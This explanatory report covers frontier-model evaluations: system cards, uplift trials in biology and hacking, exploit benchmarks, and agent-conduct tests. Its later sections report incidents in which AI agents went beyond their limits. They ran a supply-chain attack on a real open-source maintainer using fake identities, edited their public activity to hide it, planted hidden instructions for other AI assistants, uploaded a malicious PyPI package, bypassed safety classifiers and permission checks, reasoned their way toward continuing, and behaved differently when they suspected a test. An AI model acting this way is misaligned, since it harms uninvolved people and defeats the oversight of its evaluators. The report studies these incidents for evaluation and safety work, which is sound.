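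They soon had to correct part of this. Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and Pro is probably not a separate model. OpenAI (2026) states in the card for the next model, GPT-5.5, that the Pro version uses the same underlying model with "parallel test time compute", which means it works through a problem along several lines at once. One commenter suggested that OpenAI sees no need to test Pro separately because its checks on the underlying model should already cover anything that users build around it, including malicious software, and Pro is only another such layer.

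In 2025 OpenAI called its safety results for GPT-5 "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not rerun those tests on Pro. For GPT-5.5 it generally did the same, but tested Pro separately "in certain cases" where the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

Applying the underlying model's results to Pro is a fair shortcut for studying how the model tends to behave. It is weaker for measuring ability, since going from one attempt to twelve can raise a 10% success rate to 72%. Ability results carry over only if testers gave the underlying model about as many attempts as Pro gets and an equally good way of choosing among them.

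OpenAI has acted on this concern before. It ran GPT-5 Pro through its biology tests separately because extra computing can raise scores and GPT-5 was already near a threshold, as one of the critics pointed out in the discussion below the post. Testing Pro separately in such cases is a good rule, since a small gain can change which safeguards a model needs. With GPT-5.4, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately, had decided that it didn't need to, or had not considered the question. OpenAI could have told them in one sentence in the card. The same question will come up with GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web (2026) reported in September would also have a Pro version.

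### A checklist for reading a system card

1. Which version did each test use? The labels can mislead. When OpenAI writes that it tested "the base model, without system-level safeguards" for GPT-5.5 Instant, it means the trained assistant without outside filters, not the raw product of pretraining. Anthropic describes both Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, although Mythos has had training to refuse and the helpful-only version has not. Check also that the last round of tests used the version on sale. In a later comparison of eight companies' flagship models, the Future of Life Institute recorded this for the biological and chemical tests of only four.

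2. Which safeguards were on, and were they the same on both sides of a comparison? OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That sentence leaves open whether Astra also ran without them. If it didn't, some of the improvement may belong to the safeguards.

3. How much time and access did the testers have? The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take days, while tests of a specific dangerous skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early results are worrying. If outside testers had a weekend, the fact that they found nothing is weak evidence. Look for whether they got a version without refusal training, and for what they concluded. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a final snapshot for GPT-5.5, a near-final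 one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and for Claude Opus 4.6 a snapshot on which Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. A tester's name in a card is not an endorsement.

4. What changed afterwards? If a test turned up a serious fault, look for a second result from the same test on the final model, because a description of the fix is not evidence that it worked. Then compare the date of the card with the date of the version on sale. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from October 2026, and later addenda to existing cards. If a developer updates a model without publishing new results, the figures from launch may describe a version that nobody can use any more.

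## Measuring what the model adds for attackers and defenders

Once a developer knows what its model can do, it still has to measure the model's uplift, or how much it adds to what people can already do. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little if the first page of search results explains it equally well. As a formula:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best other tools

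If 25% of people complete a task with the model and 10% complete it with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Out of 200 people who try, 30 more would succeed with the model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which gives a ratio of 2.5 in this example. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks scored in different units, but it doesn't show how large the increase is. A model that raises success from 0.1% to 0.5% has a ratio of 5, and one that raises it from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3, although the second adds a hundred times as many successes. If some people succeed with the model and nobody does without it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, however, the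 lack of successes without the model may just be luck. When none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 14%. It is best to publish both rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

### How an uplift trial works

The basic design is like a drug trial. Testers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task and time limit, but only one may use the model. Graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. The testers also register in advance what will count as success, so they can't choose a flattering measure afterwards.

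Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model works alone. Without it, testers can't tell whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

The measured effect depends on which "best other tools" the control group uses. A control group with no AI shows what AI adds beyond the internet, which is more than a single new release adds when attackers already have older models. But if a developer compares each model only with the previous one, each increase may look small even as the total keeps growing, so a careful developer would use both comparisons.

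Testers also cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. The largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their five tasks together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The trial illustrates most of the things that can go wrong:

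| Threat | Effect on the measured uplift | What Hong and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| The control group uses AI anyway | Too low | Blocked AI tools, though 4 of 76 people reported occasional use |
| Graders favour one group | Too high or too low | Mixed the samples so that graders could not tell the groups apart |
| People drop out | Too high or too low | Kept all 153 in the main analysis |
| Participants use the model badly | Too low | Gave everyone four hours of training in using AI |
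| The model refuses to help | Too low | Used models without safety classifiers |
| The task is much too hard or too easy | Too low | Allowed unlimited attempts, but few people finished |
| The task differs from the real one | Too high or too low | Consulted biosecurity experts, but supplied the laboratory and materials |

Even when the graders are blinded, participants know whether they have the model. Those without it may give up sooner, or try harder to show they can do the task without it.

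### How many people a trial needs

A small trial can easily miss a large uplift. The chance that a trial will detect an uplift of a given size, if it exists, is called its power. For two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 10% from 25%, the testers need

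n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

or about 100 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for 95% power, because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm. That takes about 160 people per group. Telling 10% from 17.5%, half the original gap, takes about 330 even at 80% power.

The formula also relies on the testers guessing the success rates correctly. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a gap that wide. But only five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have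 more than doubled a novice's chances or cut them to about a quarter.

"No significant difference" is therefore a poor basis for calling a model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. The developer states in advance the largest uplift it could tolerate and may claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger.

Counting partial progress gives more information from the same participants. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure,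 but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

### Biology questions, a laboratory and a practice network

The results look very different when novices only have to answer questions at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one set of virology tasks, AI made no clear difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had given every participant, including those without AI, the key scientific paper, which left much less for the model to add.

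Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when advice is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and a novice has little chance of spotting such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

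AI made a much bigger difference in a hacking trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. They matched the participants in pairs by experience, gave each person eight hours to attack an identical practice network, and let one member of each pair use an AI agent. With the agent, 65% of participants got into the internal network, compared with 15% without it. The uplift was 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 24 to 76. Twenty people per group were enough to detect the effect only because it was so large.

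The researchers also let the agent work alone. It scored 76 points for the flaws it found, while people with the agent averaged 66 and people without it averaged 27. But the agent alone never got into the internal network. Human partners therefore added nothing to the score but were essential to how far the attack got, although the agent may have been unlucky, since it ran alone only once. An evaluator who measured only one of these outcomes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

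Of the 20 people with the agent, 15 also attacked machines outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. An uplift trial should record such side effects, because in real work those machines would belong to somebody else.

### Cyber results for recent Claude models

The cyber capability tests in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 examine the model working alone. For one of them, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147. The model's job is to turn a crash into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. There are 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each, so 250 trials in all. Another test, OSS-Fuzz, gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, without hints, and scores how far it gets from finding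 a flaw to taking control of the program. The results for three Claude models were:

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 trials | 245 | 221 | 131 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| OSS-Fuzz: trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws but differ in how well they exploit them. On these two tests, most of the recent progress has been in exploiting flaws, which an attacker has to do. A defender often needs only to find the flaw, although a working exploit helps in deciding what to repair first.

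Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a hijacked page, and without some other protections, so a success in the test would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. The model did not find 245 different flaws, since it could choose which crashes to build on and could use the same one in several trials. No human experts attempted the task, so the result measures the model's ability but not its uplift.

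The Firefox test is also nearly saturated. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, but on the Firefox test it could have beaten Mythos 5.1 by at most five trials. Harder tests still leave room for improvement. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs.

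### The biology exercise and what participants believed

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its system card describes a biology exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Each scenario had 16 participants, who worked in teams with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The same estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the estimate for Mythos 5.2 implies a saving of roughly 13 days.

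However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. Saving 13 days on a plan that probably would not work is a much smaller uplift than saving 13 days on a workable one. The 15 days are also an estimate, because no team did the task without the model.

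In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. This is weak evidence, because after two days of using the model, they could only guess how quickly they would have found the same papers by themselves. They may also have mistaken a fluent, confident plan for a good one, especially if they didn't know the field well.

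The laboratory trial suggests that such guesses are unreliable. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the people who had it became less convinced that it helped. Hong and colleagues also found that heavier users were not clearly more successful on the cell culture task.

Expert ratings have a similar weakness when few experts give them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon.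 But it objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical risk assessment.

A more useful exercise would give half the teams the same 16 hours without the new model. With 16 people per scenario, it could still detect only a huge effect, but it would measure the model's effect instead of relying on participants' guesses.

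### Who gets the ability first

The skill that lets an attacker break into a program also lets its owner find the flaw and repair it. Uplift for attackers is therefore only half of the calculation, and the effect on society depends heavily on timing. For any one flaw,

days of exposure = day users install the fix − day attackers find the flaw

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a software company uses a new model to find a flaw on day 10. It needs 60 days to write and test a fix, and users take another 30 days to install it, so they are safe from day 100. If attackers with the same model find the flaw on day 40, users are exposed for 60 days. If the attackers get the model 60 days later, they find the flaw on day 100 and the exposure is zero. This is the case for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Cutting the time for repair and installation from 90 days to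 30 would have the same effect.

But a head start is useful only if defenders can repair what they find. If a project receives 60 good reports a month and can repair only 20 flaws, its backlog grows by 40 a month, and a model that finds flaws faster only adds to the backlog.

The usual evaluations seem to overlook repair. All four cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September card score a model on finding or exploiting flaws, and none scores its fixes. A developer that wants to know whether its model helps defenders more than attackers should also measure how often the model writes a correct fix, how long a maintainer takes to check it, and whether the model can tell an urgent flaw from a trivial one.

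Releasing a fix doesn't end the danger either, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In the Firefox test, Mozilla had already repaired the flaws in Firefox 148, so a model that can exploit them mainly threatens people who have not updated.

After a release, an evaluator might track the flaws that attackers exploit to see whether attackers or defenders are gaining, but the percentage of recorded flaws that are exploited can mislead. If people record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the percentage stays the same while the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed, and a single flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than hundreds in obscure ones.

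Defenders have a harder time in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological risks are harder to observe and measure than cyber risks, and that they favour the attacker. AI may well help to design a vaccine, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it takes far longer than releasing a software update. A few months of early access would therefore give defenders much less protection against a new pathogen than against a flaw in a browser.

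### Do the scores overstate or understate the danger?

There is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what a model adds. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. But the models in the laboratory trial also did well on biology benchmarks, and the novices who used them completed the core tasks no more often than the other novices. Forecasters had expected AI to raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. In the hacking trial, the agent working alone earned more points than the average human with AI but did not get past the outer part of the network. The Firefox test left out protections that a real attacker would have to defeat.

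There is also good evidence that tests can understate what a model adds. Testing a model by itself leaves out what a skilled person can contribute. In the hacking trial, the model alone never gained access to the internal network, but with a skilled person's help it did in 13 of 20 cases. Refusals also lower scores. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets. Small budgets can lower scores too. In one biological design task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (word fragments), which would cost about $50. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources, and a serious attacker could afford to give the model far more.

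Some of the disagreement is about which model people have tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines several cyber tests into an index and puts Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with only two or three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But some people had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI suggests this may be because Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal snapshot and a much stronger one from April.

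The cyber scores are easier to trust because the tests use flaws in real software and a computer can check whether an exploit works. They are good evidence of what a model can do to a program, but they can't predict how many organisations attackers will break into, which also depends on other defences and on how quickly people install fixes.

In biology, a model's high scores on written questions are weak evidence of what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help. Hong and colleagues tested novices with models from mid-2025, so their reassuring result should not be extended to trained scientists or to the models of late 2026. They warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

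Repeating an eight-week trial for every release would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would save human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This could work for small updates once there are enough trials. For now, the laboratory trial and the computer-based one give such different results for novices in biology that a forecast would depend mostly on which one the developer used.

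## Testing what the model does when it acts on its own

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help. Many models now also work as agents, which use a browser, write and run code or spend money over hundreds of steps without anyone approving each step. In the hacking trial, 15 of the 20 people who had an agent attacked machines outside the permitted area. A test of conduct needs to detect that kind of side effect.

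Testers score an agent's actions and their effects on other people, as well as its answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a refund for a late train, and the agent truthfully replies that the refund is on its way. In the log, testers find that it ticked a box declaring that the delay had made the user miss a hospital appointment, which never existed. A grader who read only the conversation would give the agent full marks, even though the railway is paying because of a false claim. So testers record every action and compare accounts, files and websites before and after the run. They then check whether the user authorised each change, whom else it affected, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the agent reported it honestly.

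Rare misconduct adds up when agents take so many steps. While its staff were using Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but at just under that rate, ten million completions would still include almost 1,000 cases.

### Two tests of malicious requests

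The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a simulated influence campaign and two tests in which a user asks an agent for something harmful. In the computer-use test, which has 112 malicious tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% and failed to refuse 16, while Opus 5 refused 93.75% and failed to refuse seven. Anthropic calls the new model's refusal rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. That is generous in this case, although a gap of this size is at the edge of what chance could produce.

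The test of malicious coding uses 61 harmful prompts and 61 permitted ones, because security staff have good reasons to ask for things that sound like attacks. Each prompt is run ten times, since an agent may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. The results for each prompt are worth publishing because a refusal rate of about 90% can describe two different problems. The agent might accept every harmful prompt one time in ten, so that an attacker only has to retry, or it might always accept six of the 61 and never the rest, which leaves the developer six specific gaps to close.

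A refusal rate also leaves out how far the agent got. An agent might carry out nine steps of a fraud and refuse the tenth, or accept a task and then fail at it. Most importantly, the rate leaves out harm that nobody requested. The user is the wrongdoer in both tests, but an agent may also harm a stranger while doing a legitimate job, when there is no malicious request to refuse.

### The UK test of July 2026

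The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that resemble real ones. An agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data, the "flag". In July 2026 the institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

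UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first followed the rules and made no progress. It then found signs that a machine in the practice network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and chose one whose maintainer, who approves changes to the code, was a real person with no connection to the test. It planned to get malicious code into the project and have the machine in the practice network download it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

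The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and submitted its malicious code for approval. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent tried a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants and sent real people messages and files, some of which carried harmful code. The agent was still pressing for approval when it used up its token budget and the run ended.

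One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were not independent, so nine in 43 is only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

The behaviour began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected an agent using Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, which it attributes largely to human caution. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

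The institute's own choices contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it look as if no permitted solution existed. The instructions ruled out some methods but did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet against outsiders, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

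### The October replay

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, telling it that the people were real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The researchers used compaction. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the system summarizes the work so far, and the model continues from the summary. They started from the point in the run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all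 16. Another AI model made up the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued to prepare or carry out the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

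An explicit order worked much better than the facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. Testers should therefore write a task's limits into the instructions, but they cannot rely on the agent to obey them.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and examined its reasons. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that the situation was an exercise. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. The researchers counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion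 that let the agent carry on. Honest mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

To find out whether the incident was a freak event, they also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a tempting outsider. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave when it held back:

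| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
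| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasons the same way might carry out the attack.

### Anthropic's account and its own incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as the institute's replay results, attributes the agent's persistence to "momentum". On this hypothesis, which Deutscher quotes, the model's notes and earlier actions imply that somebody has already approved what it is doing. This is compatible with motivated reasoning but suggests a different fix. If momentum is the main cause, restating the limits in every summary should help a lot, whereas biased reasoning has to be corrected in training.

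Four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, provide evidence for both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in the incidents it had found by then to a misconfiguration, whereas the UK institute had granted access on purpose. In all four, the prompt said that the model had no internet access. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

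Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. It had shown individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been during its run. So the model could interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

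Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its pre-release audits. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated, and it has now added one. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two newer models scored 1% or less in the institute's 100 scenarios. A model's rate of misconduct depends on the scenario, so a card that reports only one may make the model look either harmless or alarming.

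### Ordinary tasks on real websites

These incidents all began with an instruction to hack something. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed milder cases from evaluations and everyday internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

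Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less serious than the hacking incidents. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can check little of this. A test that checked only whether the agent could fill in a web form would have counted the submission of the sensitive form as a success, so tests should score effects as well as completed steps.

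### When the evaluation does the harm

Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, the maintainer on GitHub and the owners of those websites had not agreed to take part. Evaluating agents can therefore cause the harm it is meant to prevent, before anyone has decided whether to release the model.

The obvious remedy is to cut the model's connection to the live web. Anthropic has done this for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI did the same for its frontier training after a pause in autumn 2026. The European Commission plans to investigate both companies, according to Reuters.

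A sealed test protects people outside it but is less realistic. An agent that can't download ordinary tools may fail at tasks that a real attacker's agent would complete, so the test understates the agent's ability. A network with no working internet also looks artificial, and an agent that notices may behave differently.

Testers can recover some of the realism by providing local copies of software libraries and websites, or by having another model simulate the websites' responses. If a test needs the live internet, testers can allow only a short list of addresses. UK AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitors that can block an action during a test. It also checks that each task has a permitted solution. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) rightly calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not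 the model behaves as expected. In Anthropic's incidents, models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, so testers also need to try the connection themselves before a run.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A rule that blocks any upload to a public software library, whatever the agent's explanation, would not have had this weakness.

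Old evaluations may contain harm that nobody has noticed. The institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave well only during the test, just as a driver slows down on seeing a police car. Its test results would then be a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time.

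Some invented numbers show how this distorts a score. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs. In 600 it mentions that this looks like a test of its conduct, and it never attacks an outsider. In the other 400 it mentions nothing of the kind and attacks in 40. The overall attack rate is

40 / 1,000 = 4%

but the rate in unsuspecting runs is 40 / 400 = 10%, which is a better guide to real use. Now suppose the next model suspects a test in 900 runs and attacks in 10 of the other 100. Its overall rate is 1%, apparently four times better, although it is just as dangerous when it suspects nothing.

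In the institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct only 2% of the time. Later Claude models attacked far less, but they also suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Anthropic has some evidence that part of it was, because extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test not used in the training.

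A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises a simulation. An agent that correctly realises the maintainer is fictional may attack because no one can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% in the table is hard to interpret. Even so, the institute advises evaluators to count such attacks as evidence of a fault, because agents in the real incidents also insisted that their victims were simulated. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

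Evaluators have several ways to deal with awareness, none of them complete:

- They search the model's reasoning for suspicions and report results separately for the runs without any. This misses suspicions that the model keeps to itself.
- They ask the model afterwards what the test was for. Mythos 5 identified a test of its conduct in 45% of such answers, compared with the 2% of runs in which it raised the idea unprompted. But the question may itself have given it the idea.
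- They look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Anthropic tried something similar on the PyPI incident and found only weak signs that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.
- They make tests more varied and closer to real work, for instance by building them from past conversations.
- They leave out results they no longer trust. In October 2025, as Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic withheld full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said that it was being tested. The institute likewise excluded GPT-6 Astra from the main results of its replay.

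Withholding a score is better than publishing a misleading one, but it leaves readers without information where they need it most. A developer that withholds a score should say how often the model recognised the test and what it did in the remaining runs, and should watch the model's actions more closely after release.

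## Measuring influence on opinion and elections

A model that influences an election changes what people believe and whether they vote. Testers can't find those changes in a log of the model's actions, though they can inspect a server after an agent attacks it. Developers therefore test things that are easier to observe, and a reader can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

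A test may measure whether the model refuses to help with election abuse, such as writing a fake notice that sends voters to the wrong polling station, or whether it treats political sides alike. Other tests may measure how far the model can change people's minds, or whether it can run a campaign that tries to. A model with perfect scores on refusals and even-handedness could still produce very effective propaganda, either for someone who gets past its refusals or for someone who asks for a persuasive case, which is usually a legitimate request.

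### Refusing election abuse

For the September 2026 card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 600 election requests modelled on patterns in real use, of which 300 broke its usage policy and 300 were harmless. Without a system prompt, the model handled all but one of the harmful requests safely (99.67%) and refused none of the harmless ones. With the claude.ai system prompt, it made no errors of either kind. Older models had already scored at or near the maximum. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 handled every request appropriately and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8% appropriately.

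Scores fall when a simulated user keeps pushing over several turns. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 90% of these adversarial conversations without a system prompt, and in 88% with the system prompt that the public version on claude.ai uses. The margins of error are 5 and 6 points, so neither figure differs clearly from the other or from those of recent Claude models, which range from 87% to 93%. The claude.ai system prompt raised the child-safety score from 84% to 100% but made no visible difference here.

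In the transcripts, one user asked repeatedly, in different words, for a list of campaign supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but while doing so it described how someone could put such a list together. It did better with a user who wanted a scene about a deceptive phone call for a novel. It wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel.

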